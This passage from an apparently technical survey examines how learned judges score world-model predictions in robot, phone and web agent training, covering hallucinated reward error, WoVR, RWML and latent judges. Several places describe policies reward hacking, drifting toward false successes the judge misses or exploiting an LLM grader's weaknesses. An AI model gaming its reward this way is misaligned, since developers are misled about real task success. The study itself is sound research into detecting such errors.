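| Tasks | No task data, without rule | No task data, with rule | Ten demonstrations, without rule | Ten demonstrations, with rule |
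|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 64.0 | 65.8 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| Object | 46.0 | 47.2 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Goal | 56.8 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| Long | 30.8 | 35.8 | 30.8 | 36.6 |
| Average | 49.4 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 57.1 |

All eight differences favour the rule. Each success rate comes from 500 attempts, so most of the differences are within the margin of error, but the gains of 5.0 and 5.8 points on the long tasks are less likely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues expect the largest benefit on long tasks, because random errors build up over many steps. Only the apparent successes need a second run, so the prediction stage takes only about 1.3 times as long.

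The rule helps little when the world model or the judge is poor. On the object tasks, the world model without task data predicted so badly that hardly any rollouts were reliable. On the goal tasks, the problem was the judge, and running the prediction twice doesn't help when the judge misreads both videos. Tested on real simulator recordings, it recognized only 24.5% of the successes, and 39% of its positive verdicts were wrong.

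### Good actions lost and errors left behind

None of these papers counts how many good actions its veto rejects, but there is indirect evidence that some are rejected. Wang and colleagues tried longer prompts with robot-specific criteria, but kept a short one because the longer prompts tended to be too strict and missed real successes. *HaWMPO* reports that its strongest discount gave weaker results on some tasks and attributes this to discarded practice.

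Some refusals result from how a rule is worded. In their prompt, Alzayer and colleagues tell the judge that the simulated environment has no momentum, so an object can't keep moving after the gripper lets go. If the judge applied the same rule to a real drawer that glides shut after a push, it would refuse a good action.

Exploration can also suffer, because a policy that loses its reward whenever it enters an unfamiliar state learns to stay near the recordings, so its performance depends on their quality. In *MOReL*, the final score was 35% lower for the hopping robot and 73% lower for the four-legged "ant" when the recordings came from random actions instead of a partly trained policy. Poor recordings would hurt any offline method, so not all of this loss is due to the rule.

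A strict threshold can do little harm. *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Anti-Exploration* (2024) varied the threshold at which its method cuts off imagined rollouts of simulated robots. Cutting them off later made the policies worse, while cutting them off earlier had a relatively small effect.

A trained policy may also drift towards errors that the rule can't detect, as it did under the discount in the earlier example with actions A, B and C. A veto would eliminate the detected error B faster than the discount, but would do no more to stop the undetected error C from becoming more common. The 78% precision in the invented example therefore applies only to the policy that produced those 100 actions. If training then favours the actions behind the six remaining false successes, precision falls again, even though neither the world model nor the rule has changed.

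*MOReL*'s tests provide some evidence against such drift in simple settings. The imagined total reward stayed close to the true total throughout training, which would not have happened if the policy had found many undetected errors. But those world models predicted only a few joint positions and speeds, and the reward function was known. None of the papers on video models and learned judges measures the drift directly. Measuring it would require carrying out a sample of the accepted actions at several points in training and counting how many of the rewarded successes were false.

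## Training the judge on the generator's own errors

A developer can train the judge on the world model's own predictions, labeling each one with the reward that the same actions earned in the real environment. This teaches the judge what a prediction means for real reward, while discounts and vetoes only lower the reward for doubtful predictions. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, proposed this training for world models whose design cannot represent the environment exactly. Planning with such a model can fail badly even when the judge scores every real state correctly.

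### A perfect reward function that fails

Talvitie's example is Shooter, a small video game. A spaceship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires bullets up at three targets. The player loses 1 point for each shot, earns 20 for hitting the middle of a target (the bullseye), and earns 10 for any other hit. The two kinds of hit produce different explosions.

The world model predicts each pixel of the next screen using only the seven-by-five patch of pixels around it in the current screen. When a bullet is just below a target, the patches around some of the target's pixels don't include the bullet, so the model gets those pixels wrong and draws a malformed explosion that never occurs in the real game.

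An obvious reward function checks each target for an explosion, awards 20, 10 or 0 points, and subtracts 1 for a shot. It is correct on every screen the game can produce, but it doesn't detect the malformed explosion, so it awards nothing for a hit worth 20. Shooting then has a reward of −1 in the model's rollouts, so a planner that maximizes reward would avoid it.

The malformed screen never appears in real recordings, so they can't be used to determine its reward. R(ŝ) is undefined, and the reward error can't be split into judge error and evidence error. The total error, J(ŝ) − R(s'), is still defined because the real game awarded some number of points at that step. This world model draws the malformed screen after a bullseye, so the screen should earn 20. If another model drew the same screen after a miss, the correct reward would be 0.

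The error in Shooter is a hallucinated failure, but the method treats rewards that are too high in the same way.

### Hallucinated reward error

To measure how well a judge suits a particular world model, Talvitie runs the model and the environment in parallel:

1. Start both from the same real state.
2. Carry out the same sequence of actions in both.
3. At each step t, record the real reward R(sₜ, aₜ) and the judge's score J(ŝₜ, aₜ) for the predicted state.
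4. Take the absolute difference and add it up over T steps, counting later steps for less. Average the result over many starting states and action sequences.

The result is the hallucinated reward error:

Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − J(ŝₜ, aₜ)|, for t = 1 to T

Now compare the total reward that a policy would really earn over T steps with the total that the world model and judge predict. The average gap between the two is the value error, and Talvitie proves that

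value error ≤ hallucinated reward error

Both totals are sums over the same steps, so they can't differ by more than the sum of the differences at each step.

The usual bound has separate terms for the judge and the world model:

value error ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(sₜ, aₜ) − J(sₜ, aₜ)| + 2M · Σₜ γᵗ · E[wₜ]

The first sum, again from 1 to T, is the judge's error on real states. The second sum stops at T − 1. In it, M is the largest possible reward and wₜ is the probability that the model, starting from its own state ŝₜ, fails to predict the true next state. This bound treats every wrong state as the worst case, whatever score the judge gives it. Talvitie proves that the hallucinated reward error is never larger than this bound.

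If the model in Shooter always draws the bullseye explosion wrongly, two judges that both score real explosions correctly can have different hallucinated reward errors. The perfect reward function gives the malformed explosion 0, which adds 20 to its error at that step, before discounting. A judge that has learned to give it 20 adds no error there. The usual bound adds 2M = 40 for either judge, so it can't be used to distinguish the useful judge from the useless one.

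The hallucinated reward error has no term for the accuracy of the predicted states. A world model could predict nonsensical states and still support good planning, provided the judge could infer the right rewards from them. But no judge could do this for a model that repeats one screen forever.

These bounds matter because the value error limits how badly the agent plans. The planner in Talvitie's analysis simulates many rollouts for each available action. Each rollout begins with that action and continues under a fixed rollout policy, and the planner takes the action with the highest average total. Its expected shortfall against any other policy is at most

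4/(1 − γ) · value error + planner's own error

With γ = 0.9, the factor is 40, so the guarantee is loose. A value error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 4 points.

### What the proof assumes

The environment must be deterministic. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an action earns 1 or 0. A perfect world model would simulate its own coin toss, which would disagree with the real one half the time. The hallucinated reward error would be 0.5 even though the predicted average was right.

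The rollout policy must also be "blind", meaning its choices may depend on its earlier actions but not on the current state. A policy that reacts to the state would act differently in the model and in the environment once the two diverged, so their steps would no longer correspond.

Talvitie considers these assumptions less restrictive than they look. Planners often use random rollouts, which are blind, and many environments that seem random, including Atari games, are deterministic but too complex to model. But the robot and phone agents described earlier react to what they see, so the proof doesn't cover them. Their developers can still collect matched pairs by replaying a recorded action sequence in the world model.

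### The training procedure

The training procedure extends Hallucinated DAgger-MC, an earlier algorithm by Talvitie that assumed a known reward function. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick starting points. Half come from states that the current planner visits, and the rest come mainly from an "exploration distribution" meant to cover states that a good policy would reach.
2. From each starting point, run the environment and the world model in parallel under the same random actions.
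3. At each step, store two training examples. One pairs the predicted state and the action with the true next state, and the other pairs them with the real reward.
4. Update the world model and the judge, and plan again with both.

The ordinary way to train a judge differs only in the third step, where it stores the real state with the real reward.

Talvitie proves that the procedure eventually yields good policies, on average over the rounds, if four conditions hold. The exploration distribution must cover what a good policy would do, the planner's own error must be small, both learning algorithms must approach the best model available to them, and some available judge must be able to predict the real rewards from the flawed states. The world model may remain inaccurate. But the procedure trains it without regard to the judge, so the procedure may miss a less accurate model that would have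 led to better rewards.

The procedure also requires putting the environment into chosen states, which is easy in a game or a phone emulator but laborious with a physical robot.

### Three versions of Shooter

Talvitie compared three judges: the perfect reward function, a judge trained on real states and a judge trained on predicted states. Both trained judges added up learned weights for three-by-three pixel patterns, which was enough to represent the real rewards exactly.

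Talvitie tested each judge with two kinds of world model. DAgger-MC trains the world model only on real states. Hallucinated DAgger-MC trains it to predict the true next state from the flawed states it generates, so that its rollouts stay closer to the real game. The planner ran 50 random rollouts of 20 steps for each action, and the results are averages over 50 trials.

The table shows the results with Hallucinated DAgger-MC:

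| Version of the game | Perfect function | Judge trained on real states | Judge trained on predicted states |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model can be exact | Slightly worse than DAgger-MC | Better than the perfect function | About as good as DAgger-MC |
| Bullseyes move from side to side, which the model can't track | Much better than DAgger-MC | Better still | Best |
| Patch too small to predict explosions | Fails | Poor | About as good as planning with a perfect world model |

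The last version, described above, gives the strongest support for the method. Training the world model better could not fix the explosions, because the patch was too small to contain the necessary information, but changing the judge's training data made up for nearly all the damage.

With DAgger-MC, planning failed in both flawed versions. When the bullseyes moved, training the judge on predicted states raised the results above random play, but errors that built up over the rollout had already made most of the predictions useless.

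Surprisingly, a judge trained only on real states beat the perfect function. Talvitie attributes this to lucky generalization. A judge that adds up small patterns can give part of the reward for part of an explosion, whereas the perfect function gives a reward only for the whole shape. Nothing in the judge's training ensures that these partial rewards are correct.

The evidence comes from one small game with a very simple judge, and Talvitie picked the best of five learning rates for each method.

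### What a predicted state comes to mean

A judge trained this way no longer takes the predicted state at face value. If it learns by minimizing squared error, its ideal score is the average real reward over all the cases in which the world model produced that prediction:

J(ŝ) = E[R(s') | ŝ]

Suppose a developer replays 120 recorded taps in the world model of the file example and checks what really happened to the file. The numbers are invented:

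| Predicted screen | Times drawn | File really moved | Score at face value | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File in the new folder | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Garbled folder | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |

The neat screen loses 40% of its reward because the world model often predicts it for taps that miss. The garbled screen now scores higher than the neat one because the world model tends to garble folders when a file has just arrived. A discount or a veto would have penalized the garbled screen. Training on real outcomes can also restore the reward for a good action whose predicted result looks like a failure.

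But every tap that produces the neat screen gets a reward of 0.60, whether or not it hit the button. That reward is right on average, but it is 0.4 too low for each hit and 0.6 too high for each miss. Training the judge further can't fix this, because the world model generates the same screen for both outcomes.

The judge could tell the taps apart if it also received the current screen and the tap's coordinates. It might then predict the real reward well, but it would rely on the action and hardly use the predicted screen, much like the trained evaluator in Tang and colleagues' phone experiments.

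### Robot judges with real labels

In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent test of the idea. They collected 32,000 pairs in the LIBERO simulator, each with a simulator run and a video that a world model generated from the same starting image and actions. Their judge receives the generated video, the instruction and the actions, and learns to predict the quality of the simulator run. The quality score ranges from 0 to 1 and combines progress, choice of the right object, handling, safety and smoothness.

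They trained one judge without video, one on generated videos and one on recordings of the real executions. Each then chose among five action sequences in 384 situations:

| What the judge receives | Best sequence chosen | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image, instruction and actions | 29.95% | 0.4527 |
| The same, with generated video | 33.07% | 0.4603 |
| The same, with recorded video | 50.52% | 0.4735 |

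Always keeping the existing sequence would give an average quality of 0.4444, and always picking the best would give 0.4871. The judge achieved 37% of that possible improvement with generated video, 19% without video, and 68% with recorded video. Generated video helped it find the best sequence in only 12 more situations, which could be chance. The generated videos apparently lack much of what the recordings show, and training the judge on real labels didn't recover it.

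Even this judge overrated some sequences. It scored a new sequence higher than the existing one in 310 situations, and in 219 of them the new sequence was worse. Kong and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the auditor, to detect cases where the judge's score was high but the real quality was low. The 310 choices included 23 such cases. The 20% of choices that the auditor rated riskiest contained 14 of them, and the 20% it rated safest contained one.

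They then trained a robot policy to imitate the selected executions. It succeeded 73.25% of the time with the existing sequences alone, 74.78% when the judge could replace a sequence it rated clearly lower than the replacement, and 76.25% when the auditor could block the replacement. The gain from adding the auditor appeared in all three training runs. This is a fairly easy test because the policy imitated only real executions, so a wrong score could make it imitate a poor execution but never an outcome that existed only in the world model.

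Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, build the judge into the generator. They train a small network to predict the reward from the video model's internal representation, using real rewards from recorded successes and near-misses. Its predictions matched the real outcome 88% and 90% of the time on two simulated tasks and 94% on a real one. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, judged the same generated frames and matched 84%, 58% and 84% of the time. With 50 samples per task, only the difference on the second simulated task is large. Qwen3-VL-8B was also not trained on these tasks, so the network's advantage may come from practice on them rather than from learning the generator's errors.

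Training the generator and the reward network together also improved the generator. Without the reward network, the share of videos that showed the right outcome fell in three comparisons, from 92% to 68%, 90% to 70% and 90% to 80%. This supports Talvitie's suggestion that developers could adapt the world model and the judge to each other.

Other recent systems train the judge on real data and then apply it to predictions. *WMPO* (2025) trains a classifier of short clips this way and counts a rollout as a success if any clip scores above a threshold, so one clip scored too high can make a failed rollout count as a success. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a vision-language model on a robot's real attempts. The classifiers in *Dream to Remember* learn only from demonstrations and stay fixed while the policy trains. The detector in *HaWMPO* learns from matched pairs, but its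 labels describe how far the frames differ, not whether the task succeeded.

The choice of label matters as much as the choice of video. For *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), annotators labelled 700 generated videos by the outcome each one showed, even if the matching execution ended differently. These labels are right for measuring judge error, but a judge trained on them would learn to score the predicted outcome regardless of what happened in the execution.

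A judge trained on real states can still do well if the predictions are good. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the household text game ALFWorld. A network trained on real play estimated the chance of success after each of four possible actions. The agent completed 56.9% of games when it took the action it had proposed most often, 66.4% when the network scored predicted outcomes, and 70.4% when the network scored real ones. The world model's text was exactly right in 99.7% of cases where the outcome followed from what the agent had already seen, but in only 26% of cases where the outcome revealed new objects.

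These results make the idea plausible for robots but don't confirm it. A direct test would be to train two identical judges with the same real labels, one on recorded videos and one on generated videos, and then have both score generated videos. Talvitie ran the equivalent test in Shooter.

### Collecting pairs and keeping them current

Each label requires a real trial. The sequences used by Kong and colleagues last at most 0.4 seconds, so all 32,000 total less than four hours of movement. Resetting the scene takes far more work, because several sequences must start from exactly the same state.

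Replaying old recordings takes less work, but if the generator was trained on them, it would predict them unusually well, and the judge would learn to overestimate the generator's accuracy. This could affect Liu and colleagues' system, because they train the generator and the reward network on the same recordings. Replaying only recordings kept out of the generator's training would avoid the problem.

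The labels also go out of date. In the file example, the judge learned to score the neat screen 0.60 because 60 of the 100 taps behind it had worked. If the policy changes and only 20 in 100 work, the judge still gives 0.60, when the correct score is now 0.20. Replacing the world model can make the scores just as wrong, since a new model might garble folders only when the tap has failed. A judge that treats predictions as accurate doesn't have this particular weakness, because it never learned one model's errors.

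Liu and colleagues saw this kind of failure, which they call reward hacking, on a real robot that had to push a cube into a dustpan. After the first round of training in imagination, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, a movement that the world model didn't simulate accurately. They recorded the new policy's attempts and retrained the world model and its reward network. After another round of policy training, the success rate rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. Because they retrained both the world model and the reward network, the improvement can't be credited to the reward network alone.

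Gao and colleagues collect new real outcomes throughout training. For each task, the agent plays one full game and three branches that try a different action at a random step. The system uses the results to measure how often a given gap between two scores has matched the real order of the outcomes, and gives small gaps less weight if they have proved unreliable. *Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) updates the world model and the reward network at every stage, then measures their errors on stored real continuations of the same actions. Those errors determine how much imagined practice the policy gets and how long each rollout lasts.

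## Better predictions and checks against the real outcome

Discounts, vetoes and retrained judges change the score J(ŝ) but not the predicted state ŝ. Other remedies aim to reduce the evidence error, R(ŝ) − R(s'). A developer can bring ŝ closer to the real outcome s', or have the judge score s' directly. Hansen and Wang improved the predictions by filling gaps in the generator's training data. *WoVR* does so by controlling where imagined practice starts and retraining the world model as the policy changes.

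### Shorter rollouts and an updated world model

*WoVR* trains robot policies in a video world model. Its training curves resemble the earlier example with actions A and B. The success rate in the world model could keep rising while the success rate in the LIBERO simulator, which served as the real environment, lagged behind. The two rates were closer after the developers retrained the world model on the policy's new attempts. The curves show only average success rates, so we can't tell from them how many individual rewards were false.

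The judge is a small image classifier that gives a reward of 1 if it puts the probability of success in the newly predicted frame at 0.5 or more. One frame doesn't show how an object reached its goal, so the world model has to provide most of the protection against false successes. The developers also tried a vision-language model that rated progress from 0 to 10 using four frames. With this model, the policy learned faster at first but reached about the same final success rate, and the rollouts took about three times as long.

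To keep long rollouts stable, the world model generates each new stretch of video from the first frame of the episode and the four most recent frames. The first frame is real, which helps keep the scene's layout consistent. During training, the developers add slight noise to the recent frames so that the model learns to continue from imperfect images like the ones it generates. On 24 held-out recordings, removing the fixed first frame raised the image error after 512 frames from 0.091 to 0.133, and removing the noise raised it to 0.099.

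*WoVR* reports an image error 32% lower than that of its strongest competitor, OpenSora, over 128 frames, but only 13% lower over 512. Its lead over OpenSora therefore shrank as the rollout got longer, although the paper states that its lead over other world models grows.

The second measure is to start some rollouts in the middle of a task. For each task, the developers choose the point where the untrained policy usually begins to fail, such as just before a grasp. The world model receives the real frames leading up to that point and predicts only what follows. If the grasp comes after 100 steps and errors add up from step to step, the earlier bound allows an error of 100ε by then. Starting ten steps before the grasp lowers the bound to 10ε. In *WoVR*'s illustration, a rollout from the beginning of the task ends in a false success, while one that starts near the critical moment correctly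 shows a failure.

The training method gives every rollout the same total weight and spreads it over the steps up to the first success, so each action in these short rollouts also gets more weight. *WoVR* presents this as an advantage because it concentrates learning on the critical moments. But an early false success also leaves fewer steps to share the weight, so each mistaken action gets more of it. Starting a rollout later doesn't help if the world model wrongly predicts the grasp itself.

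The third measure deals with changes in the policy. The developers first train the world model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, and the policy then practises in it. They record 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrain the world model with them, and let the policy continue practising. The table shows success rates in percent for a policy that began with one demonstration per task. All the trained policies had the same budget of 2,500 attempts in the simulator for each group of tasks:

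| Training | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the demonstrations | 63.6 | 36.4 | 48.2 | 13.8 | 40.5 |
| Directly on simulator attempts | 66.6 | 45.2 | 52.2 | 14.6 | 44.6 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 65.4 | 56.6 | 13.8 | 50.9 |
| WoVR | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 35.8 | 69.5 |

Direct training (second row) uses real outcomes, so its rewards contain no evidence error, but it gained only about four points because the policy had so few attempts to learn from. The same attempts can train a world model that then supplies many more rollouts, so training on many imperfect rewards can work better than training on a few correct ones.

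The developers measured the separate effects on the spatial and object tasks, where the complete method averaged 82.5%. The average was 77.5% when all 2,500 recordings came from the original policy, so replacing 1,000 of them with attempts by the improved policy added 5.0 points. Increasing the recordings of the original policy from 1,500 to 2,500 had raised the average by only 1.7 points. Without the starts in mid-task, the average was 79.7%. These figures have no margins of error, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

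Most of the improvement did not depend on the update. Average success rose from 50.0% before training to 75.8% with only the first 1,500 recordings. This figure may not carry over to other set-ups, since *HaWMPO* measured much lower success on the object tasks when it ran WoVR without the update.

On real robots, each policy made 30 attempts at each task. The success rate over three tasks on a Franka arm rose from 51.1% to 80.0%, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On a less precise AgileX Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 28.9%, compared with 18.9% for WMPO. Even after training, the policy folded a towel in only six of 30 attempts, up from three.

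WoVR reduces evidence errors that build up over a rollout or arise because the policy has changed, but it needs new attempts in the real environment after training has begun. It doesn't target errors that the world model makes confidently in a single step. The policy also starts to drift away from the recordings again as soon as practice resumes.

### Longer tasks in WoVR+

*WoVR+*, from October 2026, extends the method to robots with several cameras and tasks with several stages. Its world model predicts the head and wrist camera views together and updates the robot's joint positions. It also receives the commanded movement as a drawing in each view, where a circle marks the gripper's position. The circle's size shows the distance from the camera, and its colour shows how far the gripper is open. The drawing is meant to make the predictions respond more closely to the action, which would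 help against a generator that shows success whatever the robot does.

WoVR+ also changes how the robot explores. The training method adds random noise to the policy's actions to discover better ones. If the noise changes from one moment to the next, the arm jitters and the world model predicts the result poorly. WoVR+ coordinates the noise across a whole sequence of actions, so the robot still tries different movements but makes them smoothly.

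For long tasks, WoVR+ gives each stage its own reward and time limit, and starts rollouts from states recorded at the beginning of that stage, so the world model never has to predict the earlier stages. The success rate of a real robot packaging a phone in four stages rose from 30% to 75%. If all four stages were equally hard and independent, the success rate at each stage would have risen from about 74% to 93%. *WoVR+* also reports average gains of 21.09% on two simulated tasks and 16.7% over six tasks on real robots.

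Practising the stages separately can miss errors in the transitions between them. The recorded starting states may be tidier than the ones the trained policy leaves behind, for example if it finishes a stage with the phone slightly crooked. Dividing the task also means designing a reward for every stage, and each additional judge can make mistakes.

### Predictions that tell actions apart

A prediction may look accurate but omit or misstate the one change that matters for choosing an action. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent selects the forum for a new post. WebDreamer, an earlier world model, predicted that the form would be submitted and that a confirmation message would probably follow. A judge that relied on this prediction would reward the agent for a post it had not yet made.

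The paper's remedy, predicted-state matching, uses pages from which recorded agents took different actions, so the true result of each action is available. Training works as follows:

1. The world model receives the task, the history, the current page and one of the actions, and describes the page that will follow.
2. A language model, Qwen3-32B, receives this description and two real pages. One is the true result of the action, and the other is the result of a different action from the same page.
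3. The language model picks the page that fits the description better, without information about the task, the current page or the action.
4. The world model earns a reward if the choice is right.

Let ẑ be the description, s'ₐ the true result and s'ᵦ the result of the other action. The reward is

1[the choice from (ẑ, s'ₐ, s'ᵦ) is s'ₐ] + 0.4 · format reward

The first term is 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one, and the second rewards answers in the required format. In the file example, suppose one recorded tap moved the file and another missed the button. If the description for the second tap said the file had moved, it would score 0 on the first term, because the language model would pick the wrong page. The training therefore targets what Alrasheed and colleagues call an incorrect action outcome, the type of error that checks of appearance tend to miss.

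The data contain 7,730 such branching points, which yield 30,920 pairs of results. On held-out pairs, where guessing gives 50%, the trained model's descriptions led to the right choice of page 80.8% of the time. WebDreamer reached 74.5%, and WebWorld-8B, which writes out the whole next page, reached 70.2%. The ranking stayed the same when GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-70B chose between the pages, so the model had not just learned to write descriptions that work for Qwen3-32B.

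A model trained on the same data to write out whole pages scored only 47.8%. Part of this gap may be because the comparison model was poorly trained, since WebWorld-8B also writes out whole pages and did far better. Even the best descriptions matched the wrong action's result in about one pair in five.

The descriptions also helped models rank actions. In a benchmark with one preferred action and four alternatives, a trained ranking model put the preferred action first 72.7% of the time with the new descriptions, 67.6% with predictions from WebWorld-8B and 55.8% with no prediction. The 55.8% figure comes from another paper's training run, so the comparison between the two kinds of prediction is more reliable. Tang and colleagues found no such benefit for a trained evaluator on phones, where the predictions came from Code2World.

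In live tests on WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks when it proposed one action at a time, 21.8% when it chose among five, and 28.5% when it also received their predicted results. These percentages are consistent with a total of 165 tasks, so adding the predictions led to about 11 more completed tasks. The live tests didn't compare other world models, so they don't show how much of this gain came from the new training objective.

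Predicted-state matching reduces the evidence error without new interaction if recordings with branching actions already exist. But these recordings contain only actions that some agent tried. If nobody recorded a tap just beside the button, the model never learns to distinguish it from a tap on the button. The reward also doesn't penalize false details that leave the choice of page unchanged, and the judge could later count one of these details as progress. The world model is also prompted not to hedge, so its descriptions give a judge little indication of which predictions are doubtful.

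### Rewarding agreement with what happened

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) compares a prediction directly with the observed next state. In this method, RWML, the agent itself learns to predict the results of its actions before it learns to complete tasks. An embedding model E turns the predicted and the real text into vectors, which should be close together if the texts have similar meanings. The reward is

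r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s')) < τ, and 0 otherwise

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, and τ is the largest distance that still counts as agreement. A prediction of progress that didn't happen should get no reward, because the real observation contradicts it. The weak point is the distance measure. "The file is in the new folder" and "the file is in the old folder" differ by one word, and their vectors may be close enough to count as agreement.

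The developers tested RWML on ALFWorld and on τ²-Bench, where an agent handles customer-service requests using software tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| RWML, language model judges agreement (yes or no) | 14.5 | 31.3 |
| RWML, language model judges agreement (0 to 1) | 3.6 | 33.7 |
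| Reward for completed tasks | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| RWML, then reward for completed tasks | 87.9 | 43.7 |

The two rows with a language model as the judge show that real evidence is not sufficient. This judge, Qwen3-235B, received both the prediction and the observation, which was enough to reject a false prediction, so any errors in its rewards were judge errors. It sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses, and in ALFWorld the agent trained on its graded scores did worse than it did with no training.

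It is less clear that RWML's own gains come from better predictions. The paper's evidence is that rewarding only the format had little effect. But the coin-flip rewards tested by Che and colleagues helped the same underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, far more than the format reward did. This may be because once nearly every answer has the correct format, all the answers in a group earn the same reward and training stops changing the model, whereas coin flips keep changing it. If so, the format reward is too weak a comparison. RWML also reduced the share of invalid or inefficient actions in ALFWorld from 59% to 39%, which resembles the side effect that Che and colleagues described.

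RWML needs several real attempts per training task (three in ALFWorld and six in τ²-Bench), but no success labels. The agent doesn't score predicted outcomes when it acts, so RWML is not a direct test against reward hallucination. A developer could use the same reward to train a separate world model, but the judge would still have to rely on that model's predictions wherever no observation is available.

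### Scoring without a picture

A system can also score actions without generating the next screen. In *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to score three proposed actions from the current phone screen, the goal and the recent history. During training only, the model also learns to predict a vector representing the real next screen. The predicted vector must be closer to the real next screen than to the current one or to hundreds of screens from other recorded steps. The comparison with the current screen matters because image generators often copy too much of it, especially when the real change is large.

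When the agent acts, the system discards the prediction and uses only the scores. The evidence error, as defined earlier, disappears because there is no predicted screen ŝ to show the file in a folder the file never reached. But the model can still wrongly treat a tap as likely to work and give it a high score. That mistake is entirely judge error, and it is harder to find because a developer has no predicted screen to inspect.

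On AndroidWorld, the latent judge outperformed both kinds of generated screen with every agent that Yu and colleagues tried. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed for three of the five:

| Agent | No world model | Rendered screen (Code2World) | Diffusion picture | Latent judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 27.7 | 28.6 | 33.9 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.5 | 56.3 | 53.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58.9 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 63.4 |

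The latent judge was also faster. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a task took 1.8 times as long with it as without a world model, compared with 4.1 times for rendered screens and 6.3 times for diffusion pictures. Its advantage may come partly from its training on about 14,000 recorded steps.

A test of the separate parts supports that explanation. Learning to score actions, without any prediction, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate from 27.7% to 36.4%. Learning to predict the next screen then raised it to 38.2%, and the comparison with other screens raised it to 40.2%, gains of only about two tasks each. As in Tang and colleagues' experiments, most of the benefit came from the judge learning to recognize good actions.

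The system consults this judge only when the agent's confidence in its own choice is below a threshold, which was 0.95 in the live tests. This saves time, but the threshold measures the agent's confidence, not the reliability of the judge or the prediction. If the agent is 97% sure of a tap that misses its button, the system executes the tap without a second assessment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the system doesn't catch such confident errors and that the judge never reviews a decision to end a task. They also mention payments and account deletion as reasons for predicting outcomes, but the same threshold applies to those actions.

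The latent judge needs no real attempts beyond the recordings. But like the trained evaluator of Tang and colleagues, it may learn people's habits instead of the effects of actions.

### Judging what really happened

The evidence error is zero whenever the judge scores the real next state, because ŝ and s' are then the same. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* presents VLMeg, a system that does this for robots. At the start of each attempt, a video model generates a video of a successful attempt from the robot's actual starting position. The judge uses this video as an example of success and scores the real footage from the robot's camera.

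While the robot acts, a small network compares each camera image with the last part of the generated video. If none is similar enough, the system skips the judge. Otherwise, it selects the most similar camera image from the whole attempt. GPT-5.5 then uses this image, the starting image, the final generated image and the task to judge whether the robot has succeeded.

The choice of image strongly affects judge error. In a test on closing a faucet, the judge was right 100% of the time with a reference image and 42% without one. It recognized only 20% of the successes when the arm was in an unusual position, although nothing blocked the view, but was right every time when the arm was close to its position in the expert recordings. These tests cover one task, so the perfect scores are weak evidence about other tasks.

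VLMeg trained robots from scratch on 12 simulated tasks and did better than five other reward methods based on vision-language models. In tests of its components, judging only the final image led to weaker policies, partly because the arm often hid the object. Removing the judge and rewarding only resemblance to the generated video also gave worse results, because a robot could copy the arm's movement without moving the object. Rewarding resemblance alone is close to rewarding a predicted success, and the judge corrected this by checking the actual object.

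VLMeg can still make errors because the generated example may show the wrong final state. The system also picks the moment that looks most like success, so it could reward a robot that puts an object in place and then knocks it away. VLMeg needs far more real interaction than training in imagination does, with 300,000 steps for most of the simulated tasks and 30,000 for each task on a real robot. People had to intervene during training on the real robot, although less often as it went on.

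A judge can also look for evidence instead of accepting a chosen image. RoboProbe does this, but only in generated videos, so all its measurements describe the prediction. With the same approach on a real phone, a judge could open the new folder and check whether the file had moved there.

Where software can read the final state directly, a program can replace the judge. AndroidWorld's checks work this way, and the rewards for completed tasks in the table above also come from the environment. These rewards helped far more than RWML alone in ALFWorld, but no more than RWML in τ²-Bench. According to the RWML paper, such rewards arrive only at the end of a task and require careful design by experts. For instance, a check that tests only whether the file is in the new folder would not detect that the agent had also deleted another file.

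### Why a real observation is needed, and when it comes too late

Suppose the tap hits the right button, but the server will refuse to move the file because the new folder is full, and nothing on the screen shows this. The current screen, the tap and the predicted screen are the same as in a case where the move succeeds, so a check that uses only these cannot distinguish the two cases. The real screen after the tap is the first evidence of the difference.

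A judge that checks whether a tap's coordinates fall on the button is making a second prediction, about whether the tap will work. It would wrongly predict a miss if the tap landed slightly outside the button's visible edge but the button still responded. Giving the judge more information before the action can make it less likely to accept a false prediction, but only the outcome can show whether the prediction was false.

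For most taps, waiting for the outcome does little harm, since the agent can go back and try something else. The system can also try the action and then restore the earlier state, as in the desktop tests by Nguyen and colleagues. This doesn't work for a payment, because restoring the agent's computer doesn't return the money. The system can't check the real outcome before an irreversible action, so it has to rely on a prediction or do without one.

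The system can still limit how much depends on the prediction. A purchase usually involves many reversible steps, and the page shown before the final tap is real rather than predicted. A judge or a program can compare the amount, recipient and item on that page with the user's request, without any evidence error. Only the effect of the final tap has to be predicted, and the system can ask the user to approve that tap.
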